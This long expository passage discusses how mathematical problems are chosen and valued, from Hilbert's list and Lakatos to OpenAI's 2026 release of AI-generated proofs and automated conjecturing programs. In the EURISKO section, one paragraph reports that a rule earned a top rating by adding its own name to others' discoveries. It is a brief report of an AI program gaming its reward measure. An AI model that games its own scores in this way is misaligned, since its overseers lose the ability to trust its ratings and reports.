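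4. The first tetrahedron has a total of 0 and the second has 3√2, so no amount of cutting turns one into the other. Adding identical pieces raises both totals equally and does not help.

The tenth problem looked just as definite. Hilbert asked for a process that decides, in a finite number of operations, whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. The equation 6x + 9y = 5 has none, because 3 always divides the left side but does not divide 5. No simple trick like this works for every equation.

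Anyone who found such a process could have presented it without defining "process", but proving that none exists requires a definition, and in 1900 nobody had a suitable one. Church and Turing supplied one in 1936. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Together they showed how to write, for any program and input, an equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops. A process for solving Hilbert's problem would therefore also decide which programs stop, and no program can do that. The proof does not cover solutions in fractions, which mathematicians treat as a separate problem. Hilbert accepted impossibility proofs as solutions, so this one counts. But nobody could have written the theorem as a formal statement in 1900, and the missing definition became the basis of a new field, the theory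 of computation.

Hilbert's first problem, the continuum hypothesis, is about the sizes of infinite sets. Two sets have the same size if one can pair off their members. The even numbers pair off with all the whole numbers (2 with 1, 4 with 2, and so on), but Georg Cantor proved that the points on a line do not. He conjectured that no set has a size between that of the whole numbers and that of the points on a line. Assuming the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, Gödel had shown by 1940 that they cannot disprove this, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either. A program that searched for a proof or a disproof from those axioms would therefore never stop.

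Some mathematicians accept these two theorems as the answer, while others look for new axioms that would settle the matter. Anyone can add the hypothesis as an axiom, and a proof assistant will then accept a one-line proof of it. But people disagree about which axioms they should believe, and the assistant's kernel cannot check that. The topologist William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), notes that set theorists can build many "mathematical universes" that contradict one another, each of them consistent if the others are. He sees little reason to be confident that any one of them is the right choice.

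Two other problems have no finishing point. In the sixth, Hilbert asked for axioms for the physical sciences that rely on mathematics, beginning with probability and mechanics. Andrey Kolmogorov provided accepted axioms for probability in 1933, but by then physicists had developed relativity and quantum mechanics, which needed axioms too. In the twenty-third, Hilbert asked for further development of the calculus of variations, which is used to find, for example, the shape of slide that takes a ball to the bottom fastest. He said he was drawing attention to a neglected branch of mathematics rather than posing a definite problem.

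The table shows how mathematicians usually classify the whole list today.

| State | Entries |
|---|---|
| Settled | 3, 7, 10, 11, 14, 17, 18, 19, 21 |
| Settled on some readings only, or disputed | 1, 2, 5, 13, 15 |
| Settled in part | 6, 8 |
| Open | 9, 12, 16, 20, 22 |
| Too vague to settle | 4, 23 |

Only nine of Hilbert's 23 problems have solutions that everyone accepts. For many of the others, mathematicians first had to decide what Hilbert was asking, so the list did not fix every question in advance. Later generations also made new lists. In 1998 Steve Smale chose 18 problems for the next century, including the Riemann hypothesis. He wanted problems with simple and preferably precise statements, but he also had to know each problem personally and believe its solution would matter.

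### A counterexample that changed the question

Mathematicians could not settle the tenth problem until they had a definition. Sometimes they already have a definition, and a counterexample leads them to change it. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) explores such a case through an imaginary classroom discussion of polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Euler noticed that if V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

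The teacher presents a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Here it is for the cube.

1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. The total is now 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces. Every diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total is still 1 (8 − 17 + 10).
3. Remove the triangles one at a time, in an order that keeps the total at 1, until a single triangle is left. It has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the missing face makes 2.

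The pupils then think of solids that don't fit the formula. One of them, Delta, responds to each by narrowing the definition of a polyhedron, a tactic Lakatos calls monster-barring.

| Solid | V − E + F | Delta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | A polyhedron is a surface, so these are two polyhedra |
| Two tetrahedra joined along one edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Exactly two faces must meet at each edge |
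| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Through every point, some plane must cut the polyhedron in a single polygon |

The picture frame is a solid with a hole through it. The count assumes mitred corners, so each of the four sides is a bar with four flat faces. The whole front cannot count as a single face, and neither can the back, because each would be a ring, which has two separate boundaries and so is not a polygon. Counting them that way would give 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, and the formula would appear to hold.

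Another pupil sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. That would end the argument by making the theorem true by definition. Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, point out that this definition does not explain why some solids obey the formula.

To see why, we can build the frame from a straight square bar marked into four sections. The bar has 20 corners, 36 edges and 18 faces, so V − E + F = 20 − 36 + 18 = 2. Bending the bar round and gluing its ends together removes the two end faces and merges the four corners and four edges at one end with those at the other, which leaves 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Each further hole lowers the total by another 2, so a solid with g holes through it and a surface in one piece has V − E + F = 2 − 2g.

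The class began by asking whether every polyhedron satisfies the formula. The better question was what V − E + F measures, and the answer is the number of holes. This helped start topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. A prover given the original statement and the first definition could have found the cube with a cavity, disproved the statement and stopped. The disproof would have been correct, but somebody would still have had to ask a new question to reach the formula with g.

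Lakatos argues that mathematics grows by improving guesses through criticism, not just by accumulating proved theorems. He acknowledges that his dialogue tidies up the history, and not every question changes in this way. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem stayed the same for more than 350 years. In *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), David Corfield agrees that mathematicians should welcome a change in which problems they treat as central if they have good reasons for it, but he objects to Lakatos crediting such changes to proofs and refutations.

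### Three accounts of what makes a result matter

For Thurston, a good reason to prove something has to do with understanding. He measures success by whether mathematicians enable people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". He complains that the popular picture, in which mathematicians start from definitions and prove theorems, does not explain where the questions come from. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. In Thurston's view, the controversy that followed arose because people wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about this one.

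Thurston's main evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained. He believes they left because his papers were hard for newcomers to learn from and there was too little credit left for anyone else to earn. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his work and sent regular notes to about 1,200 people.

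This is one mathematician's account of why a field declined, and he had a reputation to defend. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained that he never fully published one of his most important proofs. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience.

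But his distinction between knowing and understanding does not depend on the story about foliations. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a machine producing a valid but incomprehensible proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known the theorem was true, but would still have had to discover everything that made the proof important. Mathematicians were in much the same position with the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

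Timothy Gowers, who marked AlphaProof's olympiad solutions, is more sympathetic to people who simply like solving problems. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), he contrasts them with theory-builders such as Michael Atiyah, who said he had never started with a particular goal "except the goal of understanding mathematics". Mathematicians produce far more than anyone can remember, so the results that last are mostly those that people can organize and explain concisely to the next generation. Mathematicians organize some subjects with general theorems, but Gowers argues that in combinatorics they use loosely stated principles.

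His example is a short proof by Erdős. Suppose any two people at a party either know each other or are strangers. The problem is how large the party can be without including ten people who all know one another or ten who are all strangers. Erdős's method shows that 100 guests are possible.

1. Toss a coin for each pair of guests to decide whether they know each other.
2. Ten people form 45 pairs. The chance that all 45 tosses agree is 2 × (1/2)⁴⁵, or about 1 in 17.6 trillion.
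3. One can choose ten people from 100 in about 17.3 trillion ways. The average number of groups whose tosses all agree is therefore 17.3 divided by 17.6, or about 0.98.
4. Since the average is below 1, at least one outcome of the coin tosses must contain no such group.

The proof does not show what that outcome looks like. According to Gowers, it became famous because it introduced random choice as a method in combinatorics. Someone who understands it can solve many other problems that would otherwise look impossible.

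In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Tao lists 21 qualities of good mathematics, including insight, usefulness, beauty, depth and good exposition, and says there is no obvious way to rank them. Rigour, which a proof assistant's kernel can check, is only one of them. The quality a field needs most depends on its current state, so he wants mathematicians to keep debating and revising their priorities.

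His case study is Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers, however small, contains evenly spaced sequences (such as 5, 11, 17, 23) of every length. Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured this in 1936, and Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1975. That completed it as a bounded goal, but other mathematicians found three more proofs by completely different methods. Tao and Ben Green later combined ideas from several of them to prove that the primes, which are too sparse for Szemerédi's theorem to cover, also contain evenly spaced sequences of every length. They took one crucial construction from a paper whose authors had retracted it because of an unrelated error, which would also have kept any kernel from accepting it.

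Tao concludes that a result's value depends partly on its place in a larger story, which is hard to predict. Hilbert had said much the same about the value of problems.

### Whether fame, age and dependent results are enough

A sceptic could say that we don't need an elaborate theory of understanding to tell that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving. It is enough to know that it was famous and old and that many other results depended on it, which anyone can look up.

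This works fairly well for established problems. Fermat's Last Theorem looked unimportant, but it was old and famous, and work on it proved very fruitful. Tao observes that mathematics that is good in one way tends to lead to mathematics that is good in others, which offers some support for the idea that a crude measure can reflect qualities it doesn't directly measure.

However, a problem's fame partly reflects someone's earlier choice. Hilbert's list made its problems better known, so their fame is not independent evidence that he chose well. A problem can also stay open for a long time simply because few people have worked on it, as happened with many of the Erdős problems that AI settled first.

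Counting the results that depend on a theorem ranks basic facts, such as a + b = b + a, above the discoveries mathematicians consider most important. This measure still looks more objective, especially in Lean, where a program can count every theorem that uses another. The count also misses the influence of methods. Gowers points out that one proof can be unthinkable without the ideas in another and still not use its theorem. For example, a dependency graph won't show Erdős's great influence on a proof that solves a new problem using random choices.

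When it appeared, Erdős's proof would have ranked low on all the sceptic's criteria: fame, age and dependent results. According to Gowers, it did not answer a long-standing question, and its fame does not come from a large number of applications. Yet it changed how people work in the subject.

Fame, age and the number of dependent results are least useful for choosing new questions, because a new question has none of them, whether it is brilliant or pointless. A program that scores how interesting its own conjectures are therefore needs another standard. If it counted dependent results, it could raise a conjecture's score by proving a thousand trivial consequences of it, all of which the kernel would accept.

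## OpenAI's 372 results: who chose the four thousand problems

OpenAI gave the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes proof about 4,000 old problems that mathematicians had left open. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI did not explain in its announcement who chose the problems or how.

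### What OpenAI released

Navier–Stokes had taken thousands of agents, but most of these results each came from one agent answering one prompt, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service.

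The table combines figures from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) with the Lean proof count that OpenAI gave the press.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of results | 372 | 9% of the problems tried |
| Problem fully solved | About 234 | 63% of the groups |
| Special cases solved | About 100 | 27% of the groups |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% of the groups |
| Main result proved in Lean | 300 | 42% of the papers |

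The counterexample row overlaps with the others because a counterexample can fully solve a problem. About 6% of the problems tried were fully solved.

OpenAI made its first corrections within a day of release, withdrawing three papers on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two took from that paper. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that the company had revised more than a dozen others by 8 October. On 10 October Leech and colleagues counted 14 repaired papers, a number they consider normal for research at this level.

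A kernel would have rejected the argument with the sign error, but 419 of the 719 remaining papers had no Lean proof of their main result. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's own warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". If each of these 419 papers took a month to check, one expert would need about 35 years. People also need to check that the 300 formal statements match the original questions, which nobody had confirmed as of 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues.

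The model's share of the work was cheap by comparison. Leech and colleagues guess that three hours of ChatGPT Pro costs between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes alone would have cost $6.5 million at public prices. These rough figures suggest that trying 4,000 problems briefly cost less than pursuing one famous problem to the end.

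### How the problems got onto the list

OpenAI says it published statistics on the number of problems it tried, estimates of the computing it used, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. Leech and colleagues say it published its prompts for only those ten. In the announcement, OpenAI does not say who compiled the list of problems, whether a model helped, what qualified a problem for inclusion, or how anyone judged importance. It also does not name the roughly 3,600 problems that led to no published result.

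The success rate means little without the list of problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% rate with 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, and the model is unlikely to have become worse in between. A company can raise its rate by choosing easier problems, or lower it by adding hopeless ones.

OpenAI was less open in August, when it announced solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made much progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that the company gave the cost of each success, under $2,000, but not the number of failures. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten, which would be a success rate of 2%. The October figure of 4,000 is a real improvement in disclosure, although it doesn't show how OpenAI chose the problems.

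The published results give some indirect evidence of how the problems were chosen. Fortnow lists 37 groups in combinatorics, and 12 have "conjecture" in their titles, usually beside the name of the mathematician who proposed it. His list for computer science opens with the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems no fast method can come close to the best answer. But one combinatorics result is about Snaky, a six-square shape that a player tries to complete in a variant of noughts and crosses. Whoever chose the problems evidently liked famous ones but included others too. The share of famous problems may have been quite different among the failures.

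Leech and colleagues also report that the results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics. That ranking comes from a separate website, ProofAtlas, and is based on AI models' ratings of importance, so it doesn't show how OpenAI ranked problems. It does suggest that the model didn't solve only obscure ones. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, the model solved 18% of them, twice the rate for the full list of four thousand. However, AI models that learned about mathematics from published writing probably give high ratings to problems people write about often, so the ranking may largely measure fame.

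The research institute Epoch AI is more open about how it chose the set of unsolved problems it maintains for testing models. *About FrontierMath* explains that working mathematicians proposed problems that had resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board reviewed each proposal. A problem had to be graded at least "Moderately Interesting". The selection is still a matter of opinion, but outsiders know whose opinion it was and can disagree with it.

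Epoch AI also accepts only problems whose solutions a program can verify, so that nobody has to read every AI-written proof. This rule favours questions that ask for a specific object, such as a graph with certain properties. It excludes requests for a better definition or for an explanation of why two theories resemble each other.

### A strip without zeros

One of the October results concerns the zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1, in the critical strip. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the middle line of the strip, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge that narrows higher up the strip. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no nontrivial zero has a real part above 7/8. These zeros are symmetrical about the middle line, so none has a real part below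 1/8 either, and the result rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

If no zero has a real part above 7/8, the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is at most about x to the power 7/8. The table ignores smaller factors.

| x | Primes below x | Largest error after the October result | Largest error under the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
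| 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²² | 10²¹ | 10¹² |
| 10⁴⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁴⁵ | 10⁴² | 10²⁴ |

When x is a trillion, the October limit is almost as large as the number of primes, so it is useless there. When x is 10⁴⁸, the limit is about 1/9,000 of the number of primes, and that fraction keeps shrinking in proportion to a power of x, which no earlier theorem guaranteed.

The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, so it rules out Siegel zeros. These are hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that would make primes much more common in some sequences than in others over long stretches. Number theorists have had to make exceptions for them in many theorems and no longer need to.

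Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, as describing a strong result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis). They are less impressed by its originality, since the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the intended theorem.

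Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, and they infer that it needed far more than three hours of computing. Within seven weeks, Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis, which superseded the result as a statement about the zeta function.

### Equations in fractions

Matiyasevich answered Hilbert's tenth problem by proving that no program can decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. The second result extends this to solutions in fractions, counting whole numbers as fractions. The two questions differ because some equations, such as 2x = 1, have a fractional solution but no whole-number one.

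An obvious plan was to deduce the new theorem from the old one.

1. Find an equation D, containing t and some extra unknowns, that has a solution in fractions exactly when t is a whole number.
2. Take any equation whose whole-number solutions are in question, and attach a copy of D for each of its unknowns. The combined system then has a solution in fractions exactly when the original equation has one in whole numbers.
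3. Merge the system into a single equation. P = 0 and Q = 0 both hold exactly when P² + Q² = 0.
4. A program that could decide every equation in fractions could therefore decide every equation in whole numbers, which is impossible.

Equations like D exist for some sets of fractions. For instance, a fraction t is zero or positive exactly when t = a² + b² + c² + d² has a solution in fractions. If t is 3/4, then a, b and c can be 1/2 and d can be 0. But nobody has found such an equation for the whole numbers, so for decades the plan failed at its first step.

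OpenAI's model proved in 62 pages, without finding D, that no program can tell for every equation whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other papers from the same release, one about elliptic curves, the family that includes the Frey curve, and one about modularity, which was also central to Wiles's proof. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues described those two papers as unconfirmed. An error in either could bring down this proof too, as one wrong sign brought down three papers.

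Number theorists care about the answer because much of their subject concerns solutions in fractions. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, amounts to the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = 1 has no solution in positive fractions when n is greater than 2. If the proof is right, no single method can handle all such equations, so number theorists must give up hope of finding one and will always need new ideas for new equations.

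### What the advisory group recommended

OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and says it drew on the group's late September recommendations. It followed advice about how to publish. The repository has rules for revising and citing papers, and OpenAI promises better citations and clearer writing in future releases. OpenAI says it is still looking for a site run by the mathematical community that would meet the group's guidelines.

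OpenAI did not follow the group's advice on whether to do the work at all. The group's first statement opened by saying that leading AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models, according to the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). OpenAI replied in its announcement that such testing is important because it speeds up the development of tools for science. A company does need to know what a model can do before selling it, and open problems are a good test because the model cannot have memorised the answers. But that argument only justifies testing a sample of problems, and does not obviously justify testing 4,000 or keeping the model private while publishing the results.

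*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the advisers as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion".

### Reactions among mathematicians

Signal Desk reports that more than three dozen mathematicians gave The Verge their reactions, using words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". Leech and colleagues suggested that it was perhaps the biggest single day in the history of mathematics, but criticised how little OpenAI had revealed about its methods.

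The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release the next day in a statement that Tao hosted on his blog. The association called the publication of more than 700 files "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and urged them to stop working with OpenAI.

That objection is only partly right. Mathematicians publish conjectures so that others will try to settle them. dlscience (2026), which collects conjectures from new papers, describes each as "a direct call to the community to investigate". So mathematicians had, in that sense, asked for nearly everything OpenAI delivered. But someone who settles a conjecture usually also explains the answer, gives talks and corrects mistakes, and colleagues have time to absorb one answer before the next arrives. The association argues more convincingly that OpenAI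 took on the part of the job that a machine does easily and left the rest to other people. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on the major results, which would help, but it gave no amounts.

The release may also harm careers, as Signal Desk warns. Thurston thought his rapid success had driven people out of the study of foliations. But he was one person working in one field, and he could change how he worked when he noticed the effect, whereas OpenAI's results cover most of mathematics at once.

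### Famous problems in November and December

The next large results also concerned famous questions. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. A day later OpenAI released a linear programming algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input has. Linear programming means finding the best plan under constraints such as limited money or materials. Whether such an algorithm exists was one of the two big open problems in optimization, according to Huiberts (2026) in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, and OpenAI settled the other at the same time. A version of the linear programming question was also on Smale's 1998 list.

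Six OpenAI papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture appeared on 4 December, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The papers construct spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere under continuous stretching but not under smooth stretching.

Fame very likely influenced these choices, since a company gets more attention for settling a question people have heard of. The announcements are not proof of this, because a company that tried a thousand problems at random and publicised the best-known successes would make much the same announcements.

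### Whether more lists would be a bounded program

OpenAI's list was finite, and most attempts were short. At three hours each, 4,000 attempts would take 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing and end on schedule even if every one failed. If OpenAI had insisted on solving all 4,000 problems, nobody could have said when the work would end, because some might be impossible to settle from the usual axioms, as the continuum hypothesis is. The limit on effort made the project predictable, whether or not a kernel could check the answers.

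More than a quarter of the groups solve only special cases, so even after the list was drawn up, someone had to decide which cases were worth publishing. A kernel can't help with that decision, because it accepts a proof that a conjecture holds for the number 1 as readily as a proof that it holds for half of all numbers.

A shortage of problems is unlikely to limit further lists. dlscience extracted 890 conjectures from papers that mathematicians uploaded over about six weeks in early 2026. At that rate, new papers would supply another 4,000 in less than seven months. Many will be less interesting than the Unique Games Conjecture, but a company whose model is cheap enough to run may try them anyway.

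Solving a problem also raises harder ones, as Epoch AI points out. One paper in the release proves that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. Seven are enough, so the next question is whether six are. Another paper gives a method for deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target in about 2 to the power 0.49n steps. The best exponent had been 0.5n for half a century. Someone can now ask whether 0.48n is possible, and every question of this kind is precise and has a checkable answer.

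A program that works through one list after another is therefore open-ended unless somebody fixes the number of lists or the total budget. Mathematicians' capacity to read the results need not limit it. A theorem that nobody has absorbed does little for the subject, but a company that wants to show what its models can do has a reason to publish a second list before anyone has understood the first.

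## Programs that propose their own conjectures

OpenAI's model worked through questions that mathematicians had already asked. Attempts to have a program choose the questions as well go back to 1976, when Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program called AM. It invented definitions, looked for patterns in examples, and selected which ideas to explore further, but it did not try to prove anything.

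### AM and the rules that stopped working

AM began with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets, lists and ways of combining them. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) counts 243 hand-written rules in the program. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, explains that some rules pointed AM towards promising topics and experiments, and others rated its discoveries for usefulness and "interestingness". AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with a rating. It worked on the highest-rated task for a limited time, then added any new tasks the results suggested.

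AM's route to the prime numbers shows how the rules combined.

1. AM had already arrived at whole numbers and multiplication. One rule suggested running an operation backwards, so AM looked for the numbers that multiply to give n, which are the divisors of n.
2. Another rule suggested looking for inputs that give extreme results. AM therefore collected the numbers with very few divisors and those with very many.
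3. AM raised the rating of a collection if it turned up in further patterns.

| Number of divisors | Numbers up to 12 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 |
| 3 | 4, 9 |
| 4 | 6, 8, 10 |
| 6 | 12 |

AM arrived at the definition of primes, the numbers with exactly two divisors, and later at unique factorization, the fact that every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the known ideas that AM reached.

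AM then stopped producing good ideas. Lenat had written its rules for sets and simple operations, and they worked poorly for number theory. In *EURISKO*, Lenat blamed AM's "ultimate failure" on its inability to discover new rules. AM could invent the primes, for example, but it could not learn, as number theorists do, that looking at remainders after division often helps in studying them.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could revise its own rules, but this proved much harder than revising definitions. Lenat and Brown came to think that AM's programming language, LISP, had happened to suit mathematics. Many mathematical concepts are short pieces of LISP, so a small change to one sensible definition often produces another sensible definition, whereas changing a rule about how to do research, even slightly, usually produces nonsense.

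EURISKO was also an early example of a program exploiting a measure of value. One of its rules earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something good. Lenat had to move part of the code to where EURISKO could not change it.

Some critics doubted that anyone knew why AM had worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as their example of an impressive program whose techniques are "somewhat obscure". Lenat agreed that reporting should be clearer and admitted to some sloppiness, though he wished they had chosen someone else's program. In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures.

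One such study would have removed the rules one at a time to see whether AM still found the primes. Without such a study, Lenat and Brown's diagnosis is plausible but untested. AM may have reached the primes partly because the person who wrote its rules knew where they ought to lead. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) observed that the "automated super-mathematicians" AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

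### Graffiti and the Ramanujan Machine

In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz began developing a program called Graffiti, which used a much narrower standard for what is worth stating. It conjectures inequalities between numbers that describe an object, usually a graph. DeLaVina (2003) traces how Fajtlowicz arrived in the 1990s at Graffiti's best-known filter, the Dalmatian heuristic. Larson and Van Cleemput, in *Automated Conjecturing I*, rebuilt the filter as a program that anyone can use. The filter keeps a proposed upper bound only if the bound passes two tests.

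- **Truth.** The bound holds for every graph the program has stored.
- **Significance.** For at least one stored graph, the bound is lower, and so more informative, than every bound kept so far.

Suppose someone wants upper bounds for the domination number of a graph. This is the fewest points one can choose so that every other point is joined by a line to a chosen one. If the points are villages and the lines are roads, it is the fewest fire stations needed for every village to have one or be joined by a road to a village that does.

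The table shows four graphs and five candidate bounds, in the order the program tries them. The diameter is the largest number of lines needed to get from one point to another. The matching number is the largest number of lines one can pick without any two sharing a point.

| | Centre with 3 lines to outer points | Path of 4 points | Ring of 5 points | 4 points with every possible line | Verdict |
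|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domination number | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| Diameter | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Kept |
| Half the number of points | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | Kept: lower for the path |
| Number of points minus 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Rejected: never lower |
| Number of lines minus 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Rejected: false for the path |
| Matching number | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Kept: lower for the first graph |

Once the program has the matching number as a bound, half the number of points is no longer the best bound for any of the four graphs, so the program deletes it. For each graph, at least one of the two remaining bounds equals the domination number. No new bound could improve on that, so the program stops.

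The conjecture about the diameter is false. Take the nine squares of a 3 × 3 chessboard as points, and draw a line between two squares if a rook can move from one to the other. A rook can reach any square in two moves, so the diameter is 2. But two rooks always leave a square that neither attacks, so the domination number is 3. If somebody adds this graph, the program drops the conjecture and searches again. The conjecture about the matching number is true for every connected graph with at least two points. In one of Larson and Van Cleemput's own runs, the program conjectured it from only four graphs and then stopped.

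The significance test also limits the number of conjectures. Each one must be the best for some stored graph, so the program can never hold more conjectures than graphs. Each counterexample somebody adds raises the limit by only one.

The filter does not measure whether anyone cares about domination numbers. A person chooses which quantity to bound. Larson and Van Cleemput say that the only way to judge the value of mathematical research is to ask the people who do it and use it. Graffiti's conjectures led to many papers in graph theory and some in chemistry, but its users had chosen quantities that researchers already studied.

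The Ramanujan Machine (2021) takes its interest from famous constants in a similar way. According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, it uses several algorithms to conjecture relations between constants such as π and ζ(3), a value of the zeta function. One formula it found is

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …))).

Cutting the formula off after 3, 4, 5 and 6 gives 3, 2.75, 2.722 and 2.719, which approach e (about 2.71828). Agreement to many digits is good evidence for a formula of this kind, but someone still has to prove it. The program could generate endless candidates, but only within a narrow range, because people chose the constants and the form of the formulas.

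### Rewarding conjectures that are hard but possible

More recent systems learn to make conjectures by trying to prove them. Poesia and colleagues built Minimo, which starts with the axioms of one subject and a language model that has not been trained on any mathematics, then repeats a cycle of four steps.

1. The model writes 200 conjectures. The program allows only symbols that keep each statement grammatical.
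2. The model guides a search for a proof of each conjecture, up to a fixed number of search steps.
3. The program rates the difficulty of each conjecture it has proved. It labels the hardest 10% "hard", the easiest 50% "trivial" and the rest "easy".
4. The model trains on the proofs and the labelled conjectures, and the program then asks it for more hard ones.

The rating comes from the model's own expectations. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₖ to the k steps of the proof before taking them, then

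difficulty = −log(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ).

A proof counts as difficult if the model assigned it a low probability. This standard rises as the model improves, because steps that were once improbable become likely.

Early on, the model could prove only about 10% to 20% of its conjectures, so Minimo also learns from failed proof searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may instead prove 2 + 1 = 3, which the program then treats as if it had been the original conjecture. Without this method, the model began to favor easy statements and kept proposing them.

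Over five rounds, the average proof of a conjecture in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. On a small scale, practising on its own conjectures also made the model better at proving theorems people had written, which were not in its training. These were 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches Lean.

The Self-play Theorem Prover works with full proof assistants and starts from a model that already knows some mathematics. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, have one model play two roles. The conjecturer receives a proved theorem and a lemma from its proof, and writes a related statement. The prover then makes 32 attempts to prove it. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the conjecturer trains on the statement only when

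0 < s ≤ 1/4.

Between one and eight of 32 attempts to prove a conjecture must succeed. The proof must also use the lemma, and the statement must pass a filter for elegance. Further adjustments keep the conjectures varied.

Dong and Ma ran 48 rounds in Lean, which produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. The system proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a large set of problems translated from ordinary language, compared with about 13% for the best earlier method. No system could prove the whole set, because some of the translated problems had faults like those in the formal Erdős statements. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the problems that were still unproved and found that 13 were impossible to prove.

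The conjectures helped because they gave the prover more successes to learn from. In a separate experiment with another proof assistant, Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts on the remaining problems succeeded, but the prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures. AlphaProof had used variations of olympiad problems for a similar purpose, but to help solve six fixed questions, whereas Dong and Ma wanted a method that could "self-improve indefinitely without more data".

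### How difficulty rises without interest

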